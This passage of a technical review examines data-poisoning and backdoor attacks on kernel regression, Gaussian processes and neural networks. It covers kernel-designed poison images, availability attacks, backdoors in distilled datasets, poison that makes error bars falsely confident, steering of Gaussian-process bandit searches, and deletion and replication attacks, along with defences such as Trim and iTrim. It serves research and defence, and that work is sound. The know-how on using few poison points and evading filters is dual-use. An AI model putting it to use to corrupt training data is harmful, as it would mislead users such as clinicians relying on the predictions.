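| Trigger strength in the poison point | Linear kernel | Gaussian, length scale 1 | Gaussian, length scale 10 | Gaussian, length scale 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 3 | 23 | 117 |
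| 0.1 | 201 | 5 | 49 | 201 |
| 0.001 | 201 | 7 | 77 | 201 |

A Gaussian kernel can behave almost like the Laplace kernel in the experiment or almost like a linear kernel, depending on how its length scale compares with the spread of the data. Weakening the trigger in the poison point widens the backdoor slowly. At a length scale of 10, a thousandfold reduction slightly more than triples the number of flipped inputs.

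The ridge term matters just as much. With σ² = 0.1 and a length scale of 10, one point can't flip any triggered input, whatever strength the attacker chooses. The trigger is only a tenth of a length scale long, so the model treats the contradictory label as noise. At a length scale of 1, the trigger spans a whole length scale, and the point still flips three inputs with the same ridge term. Subtle triggers therefore mainly threaten models that fit their labels almost exactly, while a large trigger can also work against a smoother model.

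These results support the claim that a kernel whose influence persists over long distances lets one poisoned point affect predictions on many triggered inputs. They cover only two kernels and one image task, so they don't show that neural tangent kernels in general are vulnerable and classical ones are safe. Even the narrower claim may depend on how the user prepares the data. Hayase and Oh cite proofs that the neural tangent kernels of simple feed-forward networks are equivalent to Laplace kernels when all inputs have length one. Scaling inputs to unit length might remove much of the difference between the two kernels, but they did not test this.

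### When a local kernel can have a backdoor

With a local kernel, an attacker can easily change a single chosen prediction, but one poison point can't affect many different triggered inputs. To plant a backdoor, the attacker therefore needs a poison point near every triggered input, and photographs of two different trucks remain far apart in pixel space even after the attacker adds the same stripes to both.

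The number of poison points therefore depends on how many separate neighbourhoods the triggered inputs occupy. In the two-row example at a length scale of 10, a full-strength point covers 23 positions, so an attacker would need around nine points for the whole row. Under the Laplace kernel, each point covers only one position, so the attacker could need as many as 201.

Triggered inputs might occupy far fewer neighbourhoods if the kernel compares learned features instead of pixels. The poisoned network that Granziol measured moved triggered images from all the other classes towards the target class, so a Gaussian kernel applied to its features could pick up the backdoor from very few points. However, that network had already learned the trigger. There is no particular reason to expect a network trained on clean data to group triggered images together, so kernel regression on top of a clean,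 fixed network is probably less vulnerable.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a local averaging model if the trigger is long enough. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) tested a Gaussian-weighted average on artificial data with two classes, using triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles to the line between the class centres. Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs, so the backdoor became more effective and less visible. The backdoor worked best when the trigger was at right angles to that line, which was also the direction in which the data varied least.

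A longer trigger lets each poison point affect inputs over a wider area. A trigger of length d moves an input a distance d from its clean version and from the honest examples around it. Adding the same trigger to two inputs a distance r apart leaves them a distance r apart, so a poison point made from one is a distance r from the triggered version of the other. If r is less than d, the poison point gets more weight than an honest example at the clean version's position. The trigger has to be long in training as well as in use, whereas faint poison works best under a smooth kernel with no ridge term.

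Peinemann and colleagues cite a supporting proof that, for local averaging on normally distributed data, a strong enough trigger can make up for a small share of poison as the dataset grows. But a small share of a large dataset may still be hundreds of points. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also used poison shares of up to 10% to study how ridge classifiers and support vector machines with Gaussian kernels learn a backdoor on handwritten digits. Neither result shows that a handful of points could plant a backdoor in a Gaussian kernel regression on real data.

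## Whether points designed on a kernel also work on neural networks

Few people deploy regression with a neural tangent kernel, so its vulnerability to backdoors matters mainly because the kernel approximates a neural network. An attacker could design poisoned points using the kernel and then use them against the network. This can work, but success on the kernel is a poor predictor of success on the network, especially when the attacker adds only a few points.

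### Why a kernel can stand in for a network

A network's output f(x; θ) depends on the input x and the parameters θ. If training moves the parameters only slightly from their starting values θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The right-hand side is a linear model. Its features are the entries of the gradient, which stay fixed, and training only adjusts the weights θ − θ₀. Linear regression on fixed features is the same as kernel regression with the features' inner product as the kernel, and here that inner product is the neural tangent kernel.

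According to *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022), the equivalence is exact for infinitely wide networks trained in infinitely small steps, and the kernel then depends on the network's architecture but not on the data.

In a network of ordinary width, the parameters move far enough during training to change the gradients, and the kernel changes with them. Loo, Hasani and colleagues study this change, which the infinite-width theory rules out, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*. An attacker can therefore use either the infinite-width kernel formula or an empirical kernel, computed from the gradients of a real network at some point in its training.

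Exact kernel regression also poses a separate problem, because its running time grows with the cube of the number of photographs. Hayase and Oh used about 8,000, and using all 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set would multiply this part of the work by about 240. At their scale, computing the kernel's gradients took most of the running time, and that time grows only in proportion to the number of photographs.

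### Designed images against trained networks

Hayase and Oh trained a WideResNet, an image-recognition network with about ten million parameters, on the truck and deer photographs plus their designed images. For comparison, they trained the same network with ordinary poison, meaning randomly chosen truck photographs given the full trigger and the label "deer". The table gives attack success rates on test photographs.

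| Poison images | Stripes, designed | Stripes, ordinary | Patch, designed | Patch, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 5.9% | – | 6.3% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 21.3% | 36.0% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 90.7% | 49.6% | 65.5% | 20.6% |
| 100 | – | 79.1% | – | 73.4% |
| 300 | – | 89.3% | – | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | – | 95.0% | – | 98.5% |

With the striped trigger, 30 designed images had as much effect as about 300 ordinary poison images. Using fewer images makes the poison harder to detect. Someone who inspects 100 random training images has a 31% chance of seeing at least one poison image if there are 30, but a more than 97% chance if there are 300.

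The advantage is smaller elsewhere in the table. A single designed image was roughly as effective as four ordinary ones. Its success rate was 85.2% on the kernel and 11.0% on the network, compared with 5.5% on the network without any poison. With the patch trigger, 30 designed images were less effective than 100 ordinary ones, so the gain was about threefold at best.

Attacks that use the fewest poisoned images probably lose the most effectiveness when moved to a neural network, because they depend most on the kernel approximating the network accurately. If the attack uses a single image, its stripes must be very faint for the kernel to extrapolate its label to every striped photograph. A network whose features change during training may fit that image without extrapolating in the same way.

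The kernel also mispredicts where the attack will fail. Under the kernel, a single designed image worked on every training photograph. On the network, the same image worked on only 0.2% of the training photographs and 11.0% of new ones. Hayase and Oh suspect that a network's predictions are harder to move near its training points, but they do not settle the question.

They also attacked ConvNeXt, a more recent network with about 28 million parameters, on two classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They used the same stripes as the trigger and aimed to make the network classify slot machines as Australian terriers. They tested one version of the network that started from random parameters and another that had already been trained on ImageNet.

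| Poison images | From scratch, designed | From scratch, ordinary | Pretrained, designed | Pretrained, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | – | 78% | 60% | 16% |
| 10 | – | 94% | 96% | 74% |
| 30 | – | 96% | 100% | 92% |

The network trained from scratch was so easy to backdoor that carefully designing the poison images made little difference beyond the first one or two. One ordinary striped image gave 46% success, compared with 10% with no poison. A single image did not backdoor the pretrained network at all, and ten designed images worked about as well as 30 ordinary ones. These rates come from only 50 test photographs, so the difference between 96% and 92% is two photographs.

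Kernel-designed poison can beat ordinary poison on real networks by a factor of about three to ten once there are several poison images. Hayase and Oh showed this on two-class problems in which the attacker knew the victim's architecture. They removed batch normalisation, a standard component, from the WideResNet because their kernel software could not handle it. They did not test whether images designed on one architecture work against another.

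### The kernel has to come from a trained network

Hayase and Oh repeated the ten-image striped attack with parts of the method changed or removed.

| How the attacker made the ten images | Success on the trained network |
|---|---|
| Full method, kernel from a trained network | 72.1% |
| Full method, infinite-width kernel | 23.1% |
| Full method, kernel from a network with random parameters | 11.3% |
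| Trained kernel, best striped photographs, no pixel changes | 16.2% |
| Trained kernel, pixel changes starting from random noise | 12.0% |
| Ordinary striped photographs | 21.3% |

Against neural networks, attacks designed on the infinite-width kernel, for which the theory is exact, did almost no better than ordinary striped photographs. Attacks designed on the kernel at random initialisation did worse than ordinary photographs. Yet both attacks worked well against the kernels they were designed on. A high success rate on a kernel is therefore no evidence of danger to a network unless the kernel describes that network well.

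Taking the kernel from the network after one pass through the training data made the attack succeed much more often, and further training kept helping until the network stopped changing. This is probably because the victim's network trains on almost the same photographs as the attacker's and so learns similar features. The attack then relies on what the network has learned about trucks and deer, which the infinite-width kernel leaves out.

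The striped photographs that the kernel ranked best also did slightly worse than random ones, at 16.2% against 21.3%, until the attacker optimised their pixels, which raised the figure to 72.1%. Hayase and Oh don't report how much results varied between runs, so the small difference from random photographs could be chance. The increase from optimisation is much too large to plausibly be chance.

An attacker who needs a trained network also needs data to train it on. In another test, Hayase and Oh gave the attacker only part of the training and validation data, then trained the victim network on all of it. The attack's success rate was 96.3% when the attacker had all the data, 94.7% with three quarters, 78.5% with half and 73.4% with a quarter, which is about 2,000 training photographs.

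These figures conflict with the main results. With ten poison images and full knowledge, the result is 96.3% in this test but 72.1% in both the main experiment and the ablation. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A misreported number of images would not account for it, at least within the range tested, because even 30 designed images reached only 90.7%. The 96.3% is close to the 95.2% that ten images achieved on the kernel itself, but the paper labels it as a result for the network.

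As reported, an attacker with a quarter of the data in one experiment did better than an attacker with all of it in another. The decline within the partial-knowledge test still suggests that losing three quarters of the data reduces the attacker's success rate by about a quarter. The 72.1% figure is the safer estimate of the attack's strength because it appears in two separate comparisons.

### Small changes to every training example

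Yuan and Wu used the infinite-width kernel successfully in 2021 for the attack described earlier, in which a data owner slightly alters every training example. The surrogate is the mean of a Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks partway through training. At training step t, with learning rate η, its prediction at a validation input v is

f(v, t) = k(v)ᵀK⁻¹(I − e^(−ηKt))y.

The bracket measures how much of the labels the networks have learned by step t. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, the learned fraction is 1 − e^(−ημt). When ηt = 1, this is almost 1 for μ = 10 and 0.095 for μ = 0.1. Kernel ridge regression with σ² = 1 gives similar fractions, 0.91 and 0.091. Early stopping therefore smooths the model much as a ridge term does, and letting t go to infinity gives kernel regression with no ridge term.

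The attacker follows the gradient of the surrogate's validation error, changing the pixels of all the images together within the permitted range. Yuan and Wu then trained ordinary networks on the altered images. The table gives the networks' test accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the value of t that worked best overall for each surrogate.

| Victim network | Clean data | Altered, fully connected surrogate | Altered, convolutional surrogate |
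|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 54.6% | 26.0% | 32.1% |
| Small convolutional | 78.1% | 36.1% | 40.5% |
| ResNet18 | 91.9% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 92.7% | 47.4% | 37.8% |

The poisoning also harmed deep networks very different from the surrogates. The damage was milder on a two-class ImageNet task with only 2,600 training images, where ResNet18's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 76.4%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

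When the attacker assumed infinite training time t, the convolutional surrogate left ResNet18 with 81.5% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for a finite t. Real users stop training early, which smooths the learned function, so a surrogate without that smoothing describes the wrong model. Hayase and Oh's attack also assumes no ridge term and could have the same problem, but they report no test in which the victim stops training early.

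Yuan and Wu split CIFAR-10 into blocks of 4,000 images and solved each block separately, because computation time grows with the cube of the number of images. This took about five hours in total. Smaller blocks were faster to solve but made the attack much weaker, because the images have to be altered in a coordinated way. With the fully connected surrogate, ResNet18's accuracy was 89.8% when the attacker altered each image on its own, 80.3% with blocks of 100 and 49.6% with blocks of 1,000.

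The infinite-width kernel worked here, although it failed for ten backdoor images. Yuan and Wu argue that it represents a whole family of networks and gives a smoother objective, which helps the search find changes that transfer. Later work points to a simpler reason. The alterations evidently form a faint pattern for each class, which even a linear model can use as a shortcut to the label. When Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted logistic regression to CIFAR-10 images for their 2026 review, it reproduced 48.0% of the training labels for clean images and 99.8% for Yuan and Wu's altered ones.

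Almost any network would learn such a shortcut, so the attack's broad transfer is weak evidence that the kernel describes those networks accurately. The review also found that synthetic patterns designed to be linearly separable did more damage than the kernel attack, leaving a pretrained ResNet50 with 47.3% accuracy rather than 55.3%. Linear separability can't explain all such damage, though, because another attack cut accuracy to 58.0% with alterations that logistic regression could not exploit.

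In the review's comparison, five of the seven other attacks of the same kind reduced accuracy more than the kernel attack did, the strongest of them to 30.8%. The ranking depends on the network and the dataset. Yuan and Wu had found their kernel attack stronger than DeepConfuse, an earlier method, but DeepConfuse was stronger in the review's comparison.

Users can also undo most of the protection. With adversarial training, a network trained on the altered images reached 83.4% accuracy, close to the roughly 85% it gets from clean data. Hapuarachchi and Xiong cite another team who estimated the linear patterns and removed them, which raised ResNet18's accuracy from 40.8% to 82.2%. Converting images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEGs also weakens the attack. The logistic regression test is an easy way to spot possible tampering, since a simple linear model should not fit photographs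 almost perfectly.

### Backdoors in distilled datasets

Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a small synthetic one that produces a similar model. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on a version in which an optimiser adjusts the synthetic images until kernel ridge regression trained on them predicts the original labels well. If someone adds images containing a trigger before distillation, the backdoor may survive in synthetic images that show no recognisable trigger.

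Chung and colleagues analyse the attack's error in three parts:

- **Conflict loss** is the training error of kernel ridge regression on the clean and triggered images together, (1/N)‖y − K(K + NλI)⁻¹y‖², where N is the total number of images. It is large when similar images carry different labels, as happens with a very faint trigger.
- **Projection loss** is the error from squeezing the full model into a small synthetic set. Their bound on it uses k(x, xᵢ) minus the part that the synthetic images can reproduce. This is the posterior covariance from the one-point formula, without noise and with the synthetic images in place of the clean data.
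- **Generalisation gap** is the difference between the error on the triggered images used in the attack and the error on new ones. Their bound shrinks as triggered images become more alike, which favours large triggers.

They tested the last prediction on CIFAR-10, distilled to 100 synthetic images, using white squares of increasing size. They measured success first on the neural tangent kernel used for distillation, then on a ResNet trained on the same synthetic images.

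| White square, in pixels | Success on the kernel | Success on the ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 65.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 × 4 | 90.6% | 25.3% |
| 8 × 8 | 98.3% | 13.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.9% | 81.3% |
| 32 × 32 | 100% | 100% |

The attack's success rate on the kernel rose with the size of the square, as predicted. The three smallest squares mostly failed on the network, including one that was nearly perfect on the kernel. Distilling to 500 images instead of 100 raised the attack's success rate on the network to 51.7% for the 8 × 8 square.

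The perfect score in the last row means little because the largest square covers the whole 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 image. Every triggered image is then the same white square, so the attack only has to teach the model a label for one blank image.

A second trigger, which gives a more meaningful test, blends a pattern into the whole image at 30% opacity. The attacker optimises the pattern to reduce the conflict and projection losses. With 100 synthetic images, the optimised pattern had a 100% success rate on the kernel, compared with 75.9% for plain white at the same opacity. On the ResNet, its success rate was 42.1% with 100 synthetic images and 90.9% with 500. Few people would have deployed either ResNet, however, because their clean accuracy was only 26% and 34%, respectively.

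Chung and colleagues also report success on other small networks, but those figures are hard to trust. They report 96% clean accuracy for a three-layer convolutional network trained on 500 synthetic images, although the same kind of network reached only 70% when trained on the full poisoned dataset. In that test, which involved no distillation, a plain white pattern at 30% opacity already succeeded 95.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the optimised pattern. The kernel analysis therefore helps mainly when the backdoor has to survive distillation into a few images.

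## Extra exposure of Gaussian processes: confidence, fitted settings and sequential sampling

Researchers have tested almost all of these attacks on kernel ridge regression, support vector machines, linear models or neural networks. The kernel ridge results apply to the mean of a Gaussian process only if the kernel settings and σ² stay fixed, and they don't apply to its error bars.

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which an attacker poisons the training data of an ordinary Gaussian process regressor or classifier. Grosse and colleagues based their warning about very local classifiers on the formulas alone. The closest study is *Byzantine-resilient federated online learning for Gaussian process regression* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhu, 2025). In it, several machines each fit a Gaussian process to their own data and send predictions to a central server, which combines them with a rule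 designed to tolerate hostile machines. The hostile machines corrupt the predictions they send, so the study doesn't show what false training points would do.

The case that Gaussian processes have extra weaknesses therefore rests on exact formulas, experiments with related Bayesian models, and one detailed study of Gaussian processes used for optimisation.

### More confidence in a wrong prediction

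Adding a poison point at xₚ changes the variance at a test input x from c(x, x) to

c(x, x) − c(xₚ, x)² / (c(xₚ, xₚ) + σ²).

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so with fixed settings the variance cannot rise. A false label lowers it by the same amount as a true one, however large the error.

In the earlier example with a clean label of −1 at 0, adding a poison label of +1 at 1 reduces the variance at 1.2 from 0.78 to 0.12 and changes the sign of the prediction there.

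| Test input | Clean prediction | Poisoned prediction | Clean variance | Poisoned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.91 | −0.80 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.55 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | −0.44 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 1.2, the range within two error bars of the clean prediction runs from −2.21 to 1.33, so even the sign is uncertain. After the attack, the range runs from 0.30 to 1.70, which excludes negative values. The clean prediction is about four of the new, smaller error bars away from the new prediction.

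A poison point can't move a prediction without also making the model more confident in it, and the same holds for several points added together. For one point, if the variance at x falls by D, the prediction there moves by exactly √D times the surprise. The surprise is the gap between the poison label and the clean model's prediction of that label, measured in standard deviations of the clean model's predictive distribution for it. At x = 1.2, D is 0.66 and the surprise is 1.77, which gives the shift of 1.44.

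People often choose a Gaussian process because its error bars show when not to trust it, but poisoning can make those error bars misleading. A hospital might send a warfarin prediction to a specialist whenever the error bar is wide. Patients with rare combinations of features would normally trigger that check, but a poison point among them both narrows the error bar and changes the predicted dose. A defender who uses high variance to find vulnerable regions therefore has to compute the variance from data that the attacker hasn't touched.

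Error bars are more useful against attackers who alter test inputs than against those who poison the training data. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) tested attacks on the test inputs of Gaussian process classifiers and found that the alterations generally showed up in the uncertainty estimates, although some models remained vulnerable. An altered test input often lies away from the training data, where the variance is high, but a poison point becomes part of the training data and so lowers the variance around it.

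The fixed-settings result holds exactly only for regression. In Gaussian process classification, the usual approximations make the variance depend on the labels too, so a contradictory label could raise that variance.

### When the user refits the settings

Most users choose σ² and the length scale to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so poison labels can change the predictive variance through these settings.

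Suppose a training set has twenty clean readings at the same input, with an average of 0 and a sample variance of 0.1. The kernel value at that input is 1, and the fitted noise variance σ² is about 0.1. The attacker adds one reading of 3 at the same input. If σ² stays at 0.1, the variance of the prediction falls slightly, from 0.0050 to 0.0047. If the user refits σ², it rises to about 0.52, and the variance of the prediction rises to 0.024, nearly five times its original value. The prediction moves to 0.14 in both cases.

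The refit can also change predictions far from the poison. A Gaussian kernel keeps the direct effect of a poison point local, but a standard Gaussian process has one noise level, σ², for the whole dataset, so a change in σ² affects distant training points too. For a lone training point too far from the twenty readings to have any similarity to them, the prediction is 91% of the label before the attack and about 66% after the refit.

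An attacker who wants the model to be overconfident could instead lower the fitted noise. Adding twenty readings of exactly 0 to the original twenty would roughly halve it. These readings match the model's predictions, so a filter that looks for large errors would not remove them.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues analyse the effect of refitting in their 2026 paper, using Bayesian linear regression. This model puts a normal distribution on the weights of a linear regression, which makes it equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel once the noise and weight variances are set. They note that the predictive variance can't rise as data arrive if the noise is constant. When the model learns the noise, each update is essentially

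noise variance = sum of squared training errors / (n − number of weights that the data determine well).

Poison that doesn't follow the clean pattern can increase the errors in the numerator, which raises the noise and the predictive variance. A filter called BayesClean is built on this behaviour, and in the illustration given for it, the variance grows with the share of poison. But the increase isn't guaranteed, because poison close to the fitted line adds little to the numerator while still adding to n.

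Most Gaussian processes have a length scale, which a linear kernel lacks, and this gives an attacker a second setting to influence. In the two-point example, the user might refit only the length scale and leave σ² at 0.1. If the poison label is +1, the two labels disagree, and their probability is highest when the length scale shrinks towards zero. The prediction at 1.2 then returns to 0 and its variance to 1, so the refit undoes the attack there but also discards the clean point's contribution. If the poison label is −1, the labels agree, and their probability keeps rising as the length scale grows. In the limit, the variance falls to 0.05 everywhere, even at 4, where the model has no data. Two points are far too few to fit a length scale, and clean data would limit such extremes in practice, but the example shows that refitting can weaken an attack or spread false confidence, depending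 on the label.

Experiments on classifiers suggest that refitting helps the defender under favourable conditions. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, argue that attacks computed against a fixed penalty λ overstate the damage, because a victim who tunes λ would choose a different value after the poisoning. In their model, the attacker moves the poison points to raise the error on a validation set, while the learner adjusts λ to lower the error on the same set.

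They tested logistic regression on three image tasks, with 512 training points, 171 validation points and up to 85 poison points:

- With a very small λ, or one chosen on the clean data and then kept, the test error rose sharply.
- With a very large λ, the error hardly rose, but the model was much less accurate when there was no attack.
- With a learned λ, the error rose moderately and then levelled off. The model was as accurate without an attack as one tuned on clean data.

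The learned λ increased with the amount of poison, compensating with heavier smoothing. A neural network with a separate penalty for each layer behaved similarly. The same team's follow-up, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), found the same benefit with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, again on logistic regression and neural networks.

These learners had a validation set known to be clean, although the attacker could see it. A Gaussian process fitted in the usual way has no such set, because the same poisoned labels determine both its predictions and its settings. In kernel ridge regression, the Flip attack still raised the error sharply when Müller and colleagues re-chose the settings on poisoned data. A user with even a small trusted dataset should therefore tune the length scale and σ² on it. A user without one should not rely on refitting to counter an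 attack.

### Steering a sequential search

People often use Gaussian processes to choose which data to collect next. An engineer who wants the best settings for a robot might test one combination, update the model, and use it to choose the next. A false reading then affects which combinations the engineer tests later, as well as the model's current predictions.

A popular rule, GP-UCB, tests the input with the highest score, which is the predicted mean plus a multiple of the error bar. It therefore favours inputs where the prediction is high or uncertain. In the earlier two-point example, suppose the multiple is 2 and the engineer has measured −1 at 0. The engineer now tests the input 1, where the true value is +1. Before this test, the input 1.2 has a score of 1.33. A correct reading raises that score to 1.70. If an attacker lowers the reading to −1, the score falls to −0.16, mostly because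 the error bar narrows. The area now looks both poor and well explored, so the search is unlikely to return and discover the mistake.

Han and Scarlett (2022) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits* as the first study of this problem from the attacker's side. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses which option to try. Their attacker can't choose the inputs, but sees each one the optimiser chooses and can change the reading to make the search settle in a chosen target region. The budget is the total size of all the changes, so changing one reading by 1 uses as much of the budget as changing ten readings by 0.1 each.

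These attacks all lower readings outside the target region and leave those inside it unchanged. The total change to the readings therefore stops growing once the search settles in the target region.

| Attack | Knowledge of the function | Change to readings outside the target region |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Needed | Lowers the peaks that compete with the target region |
| Clipping | Needed | Caps every reading at a set margin below the best value in the target region |
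| Aggressive Subtraction | Not needed | Lowers every reading by the same amount |

Han and Scarlett prove that such an attack can succeed with a budget much smaller than the number of trials. Their theorem has three conditions:

1. Every input whose altered value is within Δ of the best altered value lies in the target region, and the attacker leaves those values unchanged.
2. No reading changes by more than B₀.
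3. The altered function is as smooth as the optimiser assumes.

Suppose that, without an attack, the optimiser is very likely to make at most N₀ trials that fall more than Δ short of the best value. Then a budget of B₀N₀ is enough to send all but a vanishing share of trials to the target region. This is because the optimiser is in effect searching the altered function, so it makes at most N₀ trials that fall more than Δ short of that function's best value. The attacker only has to alter the results of those trials.

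Under this theorem, a better optimiser therefore needs a smaller budget to attack, because it abandons poor inputs sooner. For sufficiently smooth functions, N₀ grows slowly with the length of the search under GP-UCB. It doesn't grow at all under a related method that permanently eliminates inputs once they look too poor. If N₀ is 30 and B₀ is 0.5, a budget of 15 is enough to redirect that method, however long it runs.

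The experiments covered standard test functions with up to six inputs and a simulated robot that pushes an object towards a target. Each search ran for 100 or 250 steps. Han and Scarlett ran each attack 300 times per function, combining 30 attack strengths with ten starting conditions. For most functions, at least one attack redirected the search with changes that added up to no more than about the gap between the function's highest and lowest values.

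Clipping was the most consistent attack. Aggressive Subtraction usually required larger total changes, but it worked without any knowledge of the function. It was also the best attack on a bowl-shaped function whose values keep rising as the search leaves the target region. Clipping turns such a function into a large plateau that the optimiser wastes many trials exploring. Aggressive Subtraction preserves the slope, so the optimiser can rule out the area more easily. Attacks that were too weak often required large total changes and still failed, because the search kept returning to inputs where the attacker had to make further changes.

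The Gaussian kernel was easier to attack than the rougher Matérn kernel used in the main experiments, and an even rougher kernel was harder to attack than either. With a rougher kernel, each reading affects predictions over a smaller area, so the optimiser explores more before it settles.

In Han and Scarlett's main experiments, the optimiser's kernel settings came from clean samples of the function and stayed fixed. When they let the optimiser refit the settings during the search, the results were broadly similar, though the attack had unusually low success rates in a few runs on one function. Han and Scarlett suggest that the altered readings had distorted the fitted settings so much that the optimiser behaved unpredictably and became harder to steer. This gives the user little protection, since an unpredictable search may also miss the true optimum.

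Most defences against these attacks make the optimiser explore more. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett had already proposed corruption-tolerant algorithms in 2020. Han and Scarlett describe the main one as a theoretical construction that doesn't seem intended for practical use, and they did not test it. The 2020 paper also proves that GP-UCB becomes more robust if the user widens its error bars by an amount that depends on the attacker's budget, which a real user would have to guess.

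Han and Scarlett tried a simple version of this on one test function, adding a constant to the exploration term, and combined it with a larger assumed noise variance. More exploration made the attacks succeed somewhat less often and require somewhat more tampering. Assuming more noise also increased the tampering required. It worked much better against Subtraction than against the other two attacks, probably because the optimiser can treat a few lowered readings around one peak as noise, but not a change across most of the input space. When there is no attack, both measures make the optimiser less efficient, because it uses more trials on poor inputs and learns less from each reading.

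### Deleting and repeating true records

An attacker with access to a database may not need to fabricate records to poison it. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) studies an attacker who can only delete existing records or insert extra copies of them. Every record in the poisoned dataset is true, so checking individual records against their source would not reveal the attack.

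The attack works on a Bayesian model's posterior, the distribution of its parameters given the data. Each record i gets a whole number wᵢ, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it stays as it is, and 2 or more if the attacker repeats it. The poisoned posterior is proportional to

prior(θ) × Πᵢ p(recordᵢ | θ)^wᵢ.

The attacker specifies a target posterior and looks for the record weights that bring the poisoned posterior closest to it, within a limit on the number of changes. If the weights could be fractions, every local optimum would also be a global one. The slope with respect to each record's weight is the difference between the record's average log-probability under the current posterior and under the target, and the attacker can estimate both averages by sampling. Carreau and colleagues either solve the fractional problem and round the answer, or change one record at a time.

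They tested linear regression with several priors, and logistic regression for spam detection. They did not test a Gaussian process with a nonlinear kernel, and they left spatial models, a common use of Gaussian processes, to future work. One of their linear models uses a normal prior on the weights, so for a given noise level it is equivalent to a Gaussian process with a linear kernel.

In a dataset of 404 house-price records, 30 changes cut the estimated effect of an extra room from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimates for most other features barely moved. The attack mainly removed expensive houses with many rooms and cheap houses with few. Another test used a trial of small business loans that covered 16,560 businesses in Mexico. The original estimate of the loans' effect on profit was −4.71, with a standard deviation of 6.02, so the data showed no reliable benefit. After 20 changes, or 0.12%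 of the records, the estimate was 6.28, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 12.43.

The attack on the loan trial reversed the conclusion and also reduced the standard deviation to 3.22, nearly doubling the apparent precision. Extreme profits probably explain much of this. The businesses offered loans include one extreme outlier, and deleting it changes both the estimated effect and the fitted noise. In another experiment, Carreau and colleagues found that attacks did very little when the data had almost no noise and much more as the noise grew. Noisy data contain more unusual records that an attacker can delete or repeat.

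They also attacked the uncertainty directly, on a dataset of 100 artificial records. With 25 changes, they doubled the standard deviation of the slope, mostly by deleting records with extreme inputs. Reducing it was harder, as repeating extreme records cut it by only about 25%, even with 35 or more changes.

The Gaussian process formulas suggest a different balance for a local kernel with fixed settings. Repeating a record lowers the variance without adding information. In the worked example, a second copy of the clean point cuts the variance at 0 from 0.091 to 0.048. Deleting a record can only raise the variance, and in a dense region its neighbours make up for most of the loss. An attacker using deletion alone would have to remove much of the neighbourhood to change a prediction there, and this would widen the error bars.

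Removing duplicates would stop the repetition, but real datasets often contain genuine duplicates, and the attacker can still delete records. A strong prior protected the linear models better. On the house-price data, the same kind of attack left the room effect at 1.4 to 1.6 under a very narrow prior centred on 3, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 under vaguer priors. The narrow prior was centred close to the clean estimate, and one centred on the wrong value would have caused its own error.

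## Finding poisoned points and limiting their influence

A user who suspects poison can remove doubtful points before training, or fit a model that gives them less weight. Both work best against labels that are wildly wrong. A believable false label with few clean points nearby is much harder to deal with, and according to the one-point formula, some of the worst damage occurs in this case.

### Removing the points that fit worst

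The simplest filter is Trim, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018 for linear regression. It assumes that poison points fit the model badly. Trim first trains on a random subset of the data. It then calculates the error at every point, retrains on the points with the smallest errors, and repeats these two steps until the selection stops changing. If the user guesses that the poison amounts to a fraction ε̂ of the clean data, Trim keeps n/(1 + ε̂) of the n points.

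The result depends heavily on that guess. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to the warfarin, loan and house-price datasets and ran Trim with guesses from 0% to 10%. Test error was lowest when the guess was right. Guesses that were too low left poison in the data, and those that were too high removed genuine records needed to fit the model. Cross-validation can't determine the right guess, because the held-out records may be poisoned too.

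Müller and colleagues' improved version, iTrim, runs Trim with increasing guesses of how much of the data is poisoned and records the training error each time. While poison remains, each increase removes points with very large errors, so the training error drops steeply. Once the poison is gone, the error levels off. iTrim picks the first guess at which the error falls by less than a threshold from the previous guess. Müller and colleagues set this threshold at 0.001 for labels scaled from 0 to 1.

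On the warfarin data with 2% poison, iTrim reduced the mean absolute error of kernel ridge regression from 10.98 to 8.41, the same as with no poison. Support vector regression with iTrim had an error of 11.19, slightly above its clean error of 10.85. Across the 26 datasets, iTrim did better than Trim with a fixed guess of 14% for the poisoning rate, especially when the true rate was much lower. A run took 1.6 minutes on average, so iTrim is fast enough for datasets of up to 10,000 examples.

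All these tests used the Flip attack, which moves labels to the far end of their range and creates the large errors that Trim removes. In the experiments, iTrim raised its guess of the poisoned share in steps of 2.8 percentage points. Removing that much poison lowers the mean squared error by less than iTrim's threshold of 0.001 if the false labels differ from the model's predictions by less than about a fifth of the label range. iTrim would then stop at its first step, however much poison was left. The gradient attack that keeps every value within 0.1 of a real example could easily stay below this limit.

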